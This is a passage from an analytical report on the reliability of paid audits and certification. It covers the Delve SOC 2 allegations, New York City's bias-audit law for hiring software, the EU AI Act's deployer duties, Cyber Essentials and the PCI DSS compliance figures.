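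Stations with more rivals nearby passed more vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a motorist whose car they had failed, which fits the idea that competition raises R. The study was not an experiment, and cars in crowded areas may differ from cars elsewhere in ways that its statistical controls missed. But the two results together are hard to explain if stations compete only by testing well. A motorist whose car fails pays for the repairs, while other people get most of the benefit of cleaner air. An AI vendor whose system misses a gas report is in much the same position, because the vendor has to fix the system but the tenant is the one in danger.

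Auditors who check working conditions in clothing and other factories for global brands face a similar conflict. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

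The study counts reported violations, not actual ones. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may have improved since the same auditor's last visit. The results for training and experience are harder to explain this way, and suggest that changing how auditors are paid would not be enough if the auditors didn't know what to look for.

The result on repeat visits complicates retesting the lettings assistant. Keeping the same tester saves time because a new one has to learn the house rules. But a tester who has got to know the vendor's staff may become less willing to report faults, or may stop checking places that were fine last year. The agency could keep the same test messages and scoring rules and ask the testing firm to send a different person.

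### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments, became the best-known example of what critics of cheap audits had feared. It had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). The accusations came from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long anonymous post by self-described Delve customers.

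The security research firm IANS summarised the accusations in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The accusers said that Delve fabricated evidence, that it directed most customers to a few audit firms that approved reports without proper checks, and that auditors' conclusions existed before the period under examination had ended. Much of their case rests on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 reportedly contained almost identical passages, including the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type 2 reports reportedly had identically worded conclusions, with the same word missing.

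In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied the allegations. It then announced new support measures for customers, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, published another statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. The table lists the allegations, Delve's answers and the changes it says it made.

| Allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve says it changed |
|---|---|---|
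| Nearly all the reports share the same wording | Customers adopt a fixed set of controls, so overlap is normal | Stopped any automation that touches auditors' work |
| Audit firms approved reports without real testing | Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports | Removed firms that did not meet its standards and offered free re-audits |
| The platform supplied invented evidence, such as board minutes | These were templates for customers to edit | Labelled templates more clearly as starting points |
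| Delve sent most customers to a few audit firms | Customers could choose their own auditor | Opened direct channels between customers and auditors |

Kaushik conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", which is not an admission of fraud. He also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, the stolen data could still be accurate. He called some of the claims fabricated and others selective or out of context, but he did not go through the reports in the spreadsheet and explain them.

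Chio, who runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, wrote in late May that the allegations remained unproven. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April and that a class action was filed in California on 21 April. WeMoral is a weak source because it sells whistleblowing software and treats Delve's guilt as settled. The lawsuit is also only a set of allegations. It is established only that Delve has said that it fell short, dropped some audit firms and changed how its software interacts with audits.

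### What identical reports would show

Delve is right that some repetition is innocent. Two companies that follow the same standard will list many of the same controls, and auditors use standard wording for their opinions. Delve also says that a draft report is written before the auditor's independent tests. That could be harmless if the draft only describes the client's system, since the client is responsible for that description in a SOC 2 examination anyway, but not if it already contains the auditor's findings.

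Repetition is more suspicious when the repeated text states a fact that should vary between companies. According to WeMoral, the sentence with the missing word in all 259 Type 2 reports said there had been no security incidents. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident during its period, the chance of no incidents at all 259 would be about 7% (0.99²⁵⁹). If each had a 5% chance, it would be about two in a million. So the sentence could be true of every company only if incidents were very rare, or if clients didn't report them. An auditor who had checked each case would probably also have noticed the missing word at some point in 259 reports.

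The AICPA has since said, without naming Delve, that engagements do not meet professional standards if they ignore a client's particular risks and so end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the leaked reports are genuine and the auditors' tests were as uniform as the reports' wording, Delve's argument about shared frameworks would not excuse the auditors.

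None of this would show that Delve's customers were insecure, because a worthless report gives no evidence either way. Scape, one of those customers, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and work independently of Delve, which may well be right.

### Small firms as customers and victims

DeepDelver gives one customer's account of the purchase, which nobody has independently confirmed. The salespeople promised that ten hours of work would replace the hundreds that compliance used to take. They asked for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 during the call and to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. For that price they added ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test. They gave the customer 24 hours to sign.

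The low price was a warning sign. Even if the software and both assessments had cost nothing, $6,000 for 200 hours of penetration testing would have been $30 an hour, far too little for a skilled tester in the United States. But the customer wanted to finish quickly and was reassured by the well-known start-ups that Delve named as clients. This fits the lemons argument. A buyer that can't judge the work looks for other signs of quality, and a seller can easily supply a list of famous customers.

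The same customer admits adopting ready-made policies it knew to be inaccurate, because it lacked the staff to rewrite them. It also published a web page listing security measures it had never taken, and says the page helped it close deals. By this account, the small firm was partly a victim of its supplier, but it also gave its own customers false assurance. It would be unfair to assume the same of every Delve customer, since others may have done the work properly or believed that an auditor had.

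The firms soon faced costs after the accusations became public. IANS warned that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, with possible criminal liability under the American health-privacy law HIPAA and fines of up to 4% of global revenue under the EU's data-protection law. It advised them to check their claims to customers and narrow or withdraw any they could not support. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients had announced they were moving to rival platforms, so they would pay twice for some of the same preparation. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, said in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a company with a rubber-stamped report is "really paying for nothing".

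Delve's free re-audits save customers money but leave a similar conflict of interest, because Delve introduces the customer to the new auditor, pays for the work and has an interest in a clean result. Publicity probably makes a careless re-audit riskier for the firm that signs it, but a customer that can afford to would still do better to choose and pay an auditor with no link to Delve.

Small firms that paid for a proper examination also lose out. If their customers cannot tell a $6,000 report from a $30,000 one, the extra $24,000 wins the careful firm no more business, and the firm may decide not to spend it next year.

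### When reputation and liability discipline assessors

Defenders of the present system reply that an assessor needs a good reputation to stay in business. If people stop trusting its reports, clients stop buying them, and those who suffer losses may sue. For example, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron came to light. Pawlicki also stresses that most companies hire credible firms for SOC reports and that most of those firms use software properly.

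Reputation best restrains assessors whose clients would mostly stay if they were strict. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients paying equal fees and would lose them all if it were caught being lenient. If strictness would drive away only ten, a chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter leniency. If 90 came for an easy pass and would leave, the chance would have to exceed 90%. Reputation therefore does least to restrain the firms with the most to gain from leniency. A small firm that depends on one vendor's referrals can also close and reopen under another name, which Arthur Andersen could not do.

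Someone also has to notice that the audit was bad, and a single incident is poor evidence of that. Suppose that systems have a 4% yearly chance of a serious incident after a strict audit and a 10% chance after a lenient one, and that one auditor in ten is lenient. After one incident, the chance that the auditor was lenient rises only from 10% to about 22%, because most incidents would still follow strict audits that missed something. An auditor's record across many clients would be better evidence. With 100 clients, a strict auditor would have about four incidents a year and a lenient one about ten, but somebody would have to record incidents by auditor, and nobody seems to do that for AI.

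For SOC 2, the AICPA relies on peer review, in which another accounting firm examines the first firm's work, normally every three years. A reviewer who reads only one file cannot see whether it matches the firm's others. Since May 2026, the AICPA has advised reviewers who suspect trouble to compare several engagements, often about five. Five reports picked at random have an 81% chance of including at least two from the same template if half of the firm's reports come from it, and a 26% chance if a fifth do.

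Either figure would be above the 15% in the earlier example, but the penalty may be much less than $200,000. Under the Journal of Accountancy guidance, a firm with a poor review may have to revise its procedures or let an outsider check finished work. If that costs $50,000, the chance of detection needed to deter leniency towards a $30,000 client rises to 60%. The firm under review also usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest. The AICPA's "enhanced oversight" is closer to the rechecks in Gujarat, because an expert examines the reviewer's conclusions on an engagement.

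Liability also has gaps, because the person who suffers from a lenient audit is often not the auditor's client. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on its accounts when buying shares. A lettings agency that relied on its vendor's report could face the same problem, unless the assessor knew that the agency would use the report and accepted responsibility to it. The agency would also have to show that a proper audit would have found the fault. Liability is a stronger threat to the auditor when the contract names the report's reader, the tests are on record and the loss is easy to trace.

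The agency cannot change who pays its vendor's auditor, but it can ask about the auditor. IANS suggests finding out whether the auditor has a business relationship with the compliance platform and how many clients it audits in a year. The number of clients allows a rough check that requires no technical knowledge. If five examiners each work about 1,600 hours a year and together sign 600 reports, they have about 13 hours for each report, including the writing. The director should then ask what the examiners could have tested in that time.

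## Audits required by law: New York City's rules for hiring software

Many companies buy an audit only because a customer asks for one. A government can also require an audit, and decide what it covers and who may carry it out. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it passed in late 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, and it makes the deployer responsible for them.

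### What an employer has to do

New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

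The audit compares how people of different sexes and ethnic groups fare, separately and in combination. It does not cover age or disability. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the summary must give the number of people the auditor left out because their category was unknown. The auditor may also skip the calculation for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

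Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. But the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert, as *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out. The company that built the tool has no duties under the law, partly because the city has little power over firms based elsewhere. Most employers rent their software, so they must get an audit of a system they cannot inspect.

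The auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", according to the rule as quoted by the National Law Review, and must have no material financial interest in the tool. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits. The law does not require the auditor to have a licence or accreditation. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts, reports that some early audits came from another department of the employer.

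### The impact ratio

The main number in the published summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

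Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

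### Forty applicants

A small employer's own data usually cover too few applicants to show whether a hiring tool is biased. Suppose 20 women and 20 men apply for a job and the tool selects four women and six men. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is again 0.67, but it would have been 1.0 if the tool had selected one more woman and one fewer man. If the tool ignored sex entirely and picked ten of the 40 applicants at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 72% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.

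If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the ratio of the selection rates is still about 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 30%, an auditor needs about 300 applicants of each sex. An employer with 40 applicants a year would need about 15 years to collect that many.

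The city's rule lets an employer rely on data from a tool's other users if it has never used the tool itself, or if it gives the auditor its own records, however few (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). When there is not enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data. The audit summary must then explain why, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

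Pooling gives the auditor enough applicants, but the result describes the tool's average customer. If the vendor's pool contains 5,000 women, of whom the tool selected 28.5%, and 5,000 men, of whom it selected 30%, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.950. Adding the small employer's 40 applicants changes it to 0.949. Even if the tool had selected none of that employer's 20 women, the pooled ratio would still be 0.946. The audit on the small employer's website therefore will not show whether that employer has set an unusual cut-off that screens out most women.

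The employer posts this inherited assurance under its own name. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that had posted the audit. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of the vendor HireVue's tools with many identical results, probably because the audits drew on the same analyses. The rule on pooling may well allow this.

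An employer that wants to know more could ask the vendor to let a tester submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name or another sign of the applicant's sex. The tester can create hundreds of pairs without waiting for real applicants, and can apply the employer's own cut-off. But the test would miss a penalty for career breaks, which are more common among women, because both CVs in a pair would lose the same points.

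### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Of the reports, 75% used real hiring data, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. In at least one case, the test data were scores from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

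Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x people are unknown, and a group has *a* known applicants of whom *s* were successful, its true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

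Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, a ratio of 0.8, and 50 more applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and ethnicity, the share would be 28%.

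As published, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. In an earlier collection by Wright and colleagues, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. (They also report that 96% were above the threshold, but nine of 386 would make it 98%.) The two findings are roughly consistent, though the researchers counted different things. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio.

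Unpublished audits may show worse results than published ones. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

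### How many employers complied

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job-seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were hiring in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

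An employer can also decide that the law does not cover its tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

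The study covered the law's first few months and drew its sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about small employers. Later counts were still low. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) found about 20 published audits in March 2024, in a city with more than 200,000 employers. Nobody knows how many of those employers use a tool that the law covers, so this count doesn't give a compliance rate either.

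### What auditors met

The calculation is simple enough for software to do. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a product their audit firm built to do it in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Auditors had far more trouble getting the data. Vendors held it and cited trade secrets or confidentiality agreements when withholding it, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to obtain it. The law gives auditors no right to vendors' records.

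Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and a few argued that this made bias impossible. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the American population is. Some auditors guessed ethnicity from names, although the rules forbid it. Another auditor pointed out that the city's guidance barely mentions how to sample the data, so a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

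The auditors also disagreed about their role. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others advised clients on how to reduce bias. A few helped clients prepare for an audit and refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not give advice.

### The state's check on the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

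The department had examined 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that it found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. A fuller account, Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, confirms the figure of 17 and describes the city's findings as minimal. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

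None of the 17 possible violations has been proved, and one company may account for several. But the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit, so they were probably among the most conscientious. The comparison therefore leaves out employers that published no audit, where most of the serious breaches would be.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and complaining was difficult. State auditors made test calls to the city's public helpline, and most never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a caller who got through would have needed to know that the employer had used a tool, and candidates have no reason to suspect one if the employer hides it.

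Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The state's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The department's reply supports the auditors' conclusion, because the department blamed a shortage of resources, not a lack of power. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of published audits. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to investigate all of the 17 potential violations.

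The department has since become more active in general. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. No fine under Local Law 144 seems to be public yet. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

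### Why so few audits appeared

The law may cover few tools, employers may use their discretion to avoid it, the city may enforce it too weakly, or auditors may do poor work. Poor auditing can explain why some reports are weak, but not why others are missing. It probably accounts for some of the 17 potential violations and for the random test scores, though the rules permit much of what Gerchick and colleagues criticise, including pooling and the use of the median.

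The law's scope and employers' discretion explain most of the missing audits. The two are hard to separate because whether a tool is covered depends on how the employer says it uses the score. The best direct evidence is the 23 employers that considered themselves exempt. Some may be right, since in many companies a recruiter does make the decision. Others may have added a nominal approval step by a recruiter to avoid an audit.

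Weak enforcement better explains why some employers paid for an audit of a covered tool and kept it private, since they had already accepted that the law applied to them. If publishing a ratio of 0.67 would add $25,000 (an invented figure) to an employer's expected legal costs over the next year, keeping the audit private would be cheaper unless the chance of paying the maximum penalty of $547,500 was above 4.6%. At $500 a day, the threshold would be 13.7%. With hardly any enforcement, the employer could reasonably put the chance near zero.

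More inspections would therefore uncover some hidden audits, but many employers could still claim exemptions that the city would struggle to disprove. Wright and colleagues suggest defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that any software for scoring or ranking applicants would count, whatever weight the employer gives the score. The city could inspect a random sample of employers with no published audit to find out which problem is larger. The low number of published audits would be harmless if most of these employers used no scoring software, but would point to evasion if most relied on its scores to decide who got an interview.

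### Whether an audit changed anything

No public evidence shows that an audit under this law led a vendor to change its tool or an employer to hire differently. The law does not require either, even when the results are bad. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits across years, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Some follow-ups reused data from the same period, and many did not give a version number for the tool. A better impact ratio in the later report could therefore come from a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

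The law also seems to have changed employers' behaviour in other ways. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had done the same. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the recruiters who replaced the software are, and the law does not require audits of recruiters. Some auditors also told Groves and colleagues that clients had improved their records and begun to discuss how they use AI. That would be a gain in safety capability, but the auditors sell the advice that goes with it, so they have an interest in reporting such improvements.

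A better study would not be difficult. Researchers could run the same CVs through a tool before and after its audit, and compare any changes in its results with those in similar unaudited tools. They would need the vendors' cooperation, which the law does not require.

### Deployers' duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also treats hiring software as high-risk but sets different duties for deployers. Under Article 26, an employer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign a person with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell workers and candidates that it uses the system.

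These duties resemble what nuclear regulators expect of an intelligent customer, and an employer cannot meet them just by buying a report. But the Act does not generally require employers to hire an outside auditor, and suppliers of hiring software can usually assess their own products. So a small employer in the EU may have a competent person in charge of a tool that no third party has tested.

The Act's approach has produced no results yet because the EU has postponed the duties for hiring software to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. For a small company, the maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A 40-person firm with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. New York's theoretical maximum is several times higher, but has had little effect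 on employers who do not expect to pay it.

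## Security certification for small firms: Cyber Essentials and the payment-card standard

New York's law required employers to get a statistical audit, which provides little information about a firm with 40 applicants a year. Two older security schemes have simpler requirements for small firms. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic defences against hackers. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies created, applies to every business that takes card payments. Both let small firms do most of the checking themselves, and both have run long enough for researchers to study whether they work.

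### Five controls and two levels

Cyber Essentials aims to stop what the security industry calls commodity attacks. *The reality of cyber risk*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, describes these as automated, high-volume and indiscriminate. Criminals use ready-made tools to search the internet for outdated software and badly set-up accounts, then attack whatever they find. The scheme does not claim to stop a skilled attacker who has chosen a particular victim.

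DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) sets out the five controls. The examples are for the lettings agency's own computers.

| Control | Purpose | At the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Let in only the connections the organisation needs | Nobody outside the office can reach the router's settings |
| Secure configuration | Remove weaknesses in how devices are set up | Staff change default passwords and delete unused software |
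| User access control | Give accounts only to the right people, with only the access they need | A negotiator who leaves loses access to tenants' files |
| Malware protection | Stop harmful software from running | Every laptop has working antivirus software |
| Security updates | Fix known weaknesses once a fix exists | Laptops get important updates within 14 days |

For the basic level of Cyber Essentials, the organisation answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. In recent years the basic level has cost roughly £300 to £600 plus VAT, depending on the number of staff. Assessors quote individually for Plus, and a small firm can expect to pay well over £1,000.

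The UK's National Cyber Security Centre counted 37,298 basic Cyber Essentials certificates and 11,950 Cyber Essentials Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, a small share of the country's 5.6 million organisations. In 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the scheme had certified 31% of large firms but only 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. In *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024), Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI said that such low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

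Many organisations get certified because a customer requires it. A government contract requirement was the most common main reason for first getting certified, given by 35% of holders.

### What the controls can stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, is the main technical study of the five controls. It is a desk review and involved no test attacks. The team randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software vulnerabilities in a public database for the two years before 2015. They then reviewed the networks and settings of four small and medium-sized firms (a finance company, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel) and interviewed staff to see which of the 200 vulnerabilities applied to each firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each vulnerability.

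Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69.3%), partly deal with 40 (29.2%) and do nothing about two, which no update could fix. Installing updates helped most often, but 38 of the 40 partial results were partial because a supplier had to release a fix first.

DSIT cites an earlier report on the same research as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities. That is close to the share mitigated fully or partly (98.5%), so it probably counts weaknesses that stay open until a supplier acts. Both figures depend on firms applying the controls almost perfectly. Such and colleagues warn that firms often install updates late, and that a certified firm may not follow the rules as closely as its certificate implies. Their study did not cover phishing, dishonest staff or targeted attacks. They also point out that any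 cloud service is only as secure as its provider makes it, and the lettings agency's assistant is a cloud service.

The study is good evidence that the list is well chosen. A firm that adopts it gets most of the protection it needs against one common kind of attack without working out what to check. Choosing the scope was one of the hardest jobs for the deployers in Singapore's AI pilot, and here the government has already done it.

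### What certified organisations learned

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the holders, 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of security risks, and 76% had since taken measures beyond the five controls. One large company discovered through certification that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life. In follow-up interviews, ten of 33 holders said their certification body regularly gave them useful advice.

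However, organisations that had never been certified felt about as knowledgeable and confident as certified ones. DSIT suspects overconfidence, which is plausible because the uncertified group was much less worried about an attack (3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8). The survey probably also missed the organisations that knew least, since some that declined to take part said they outsourced their IT and did not feel confident talking about security. Self-ratings cannot settle whether certification taught organisations anything. The evaluators could have found out by giving both groups the same short test, such as spotting the faults in a sample set-up.

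Certification can also work without the firm learning much. Kirbys, a Yorkshire law firm with 10 to 49 staff, decided to strengthen its defences after talking to the IT company it already paid to look after its systems. Cyber Essentials specifies five controls, so an outside technician can do most of the work and the firm's director can check that it was done.

Certification to ISO 27001, the information-security management standard, does not guarantee that an organisation meets the five Cyber Essentials controls. DSIT surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the controls.

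### How much of the fall in insurance claims is selection

Supporters most often quote a figure from insurers. According to DSIT, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. By October 2024 the figure was 92%, and a minister cited it in a speech, saying the UK government could "now prove" that the scheme works. DSIT's own evaluation is more cautious, and its evaluators did not try to count successful attacks, because these are rare and often go unreported.

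The 92% may partly reflect who gets certified, because careful firms may be more likely to apply. When DSIT asked certificate holders how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Holders may overstate this, but if their answers are roughly right, most would have made few claims even without certification.

Invented claim rates show how much this could matter. Suppose uncertified firms make 25 claims per 1,000 firms each year and certified firms make two, or 92% fewer. Suppose also that firms with all five controls make two claims per 1,000, certified or not. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses said they had all five controls. If the same share of the uncertified firms in this example have them, the other 80% must make about 31 claims per 1,000 to bring the average to 25. The certificate's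 effect then depends on how many certified firms would have had the controls without it.

| Certified firms that would have had the controls anyway | Claims per 1,000 if they had not been certified | Claims prevented by certification | Share of the 23-claim gap due to certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0 | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | 16.4 | 88% | 63% |
| 85% | 6.3 | 68% | 19% |
| 95% | 3.4 | 42% | 6% |
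| 100% | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

Every row of the table is consistent with the minister's 92%, including the last, in which certification achieves nothing. Certificate holders' own answers suggest that the lower rows are closer to the truth. At 85%, where certification changed only the other 15% of certified firms, selection accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between certified and uncertified firms. Certification still prevents two-thirds of the claims that certified firms would otherwise have made, because the firms it changed would have made most of them.

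Even the 68% estimate is probably too high, because firms that seek certification may also train their staff and keep good backups, neither of which is among the five controls. If the 15% would have made only half as many claims as other firms without the controls, certification would prevent 50% of claims instead of 68%. That figure is a guess, but it would still be a very good return on a few hundred pounds.

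Compulsory certification gives better evidence because firms do not choose whether to take part. The NCSC describes a large wealth-management company that asked more than 2,800 independent partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports around 80% fewer security incidents. These firms had little choice, so careful firms opting in is a less likely explanation for the drop. But the company may have made other security changes at the same time, and the account doesn't compare these firms with similar uncertified ones. A company in this position could have its partner firms certify in a random order over two years, and compare incidents at certified firms with incidents at firms still waiting.

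### Self-assessment and outside assessment for card payments

PCI DSS is much longer than Cyber Essentials. It has 12 main requirements, which break down into hundreds of detailed ones. The main requirements include protecting stored card data, restricting access to it and testing security regularly. All merchants have to comply, but how they prove it depends mainly on how many card payments they take.

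Small merchants usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire every year, and some also need regular automated external scans of their systems. The questionnaire is shortest for a shop whose website sends customers to a payment company's page, because the shop never handles the card numbers. The largest merchants, those with more than 6 million card payments a year (Vijayan, 2015), need a yearly assessment that normally involves an outside assessor. PCI SSC maintains the standard, but the card companies enforce it, mostly through the banks that process merchants' payments.

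The best-known record of compliance comes from Verizon, which sells these assessments. Its consultants, and more recently some other assessment firms, collect results from interim assessments done some months before the yearly deadline. The results therefore show how well companies maintain their controls when certification isn't imminent. Nearly all of the companies had passed before. The table's figures for 2012 to 2014 come from Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017), and the rest come from its *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

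| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2013 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2014 | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Even in the best year, almost half the companies were no longer fully compliant. Verizon thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to the sharp fall to 14.3%, but the sample was also small. The percentages for 2023 fit a group of about 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 25%. Verizon does not claim that its sample represents all companies. The sample includes only companies that had a full outside assessment, so it doesn't directly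 measure compliance at a business, such as a café, that fills in its own questionnaire.

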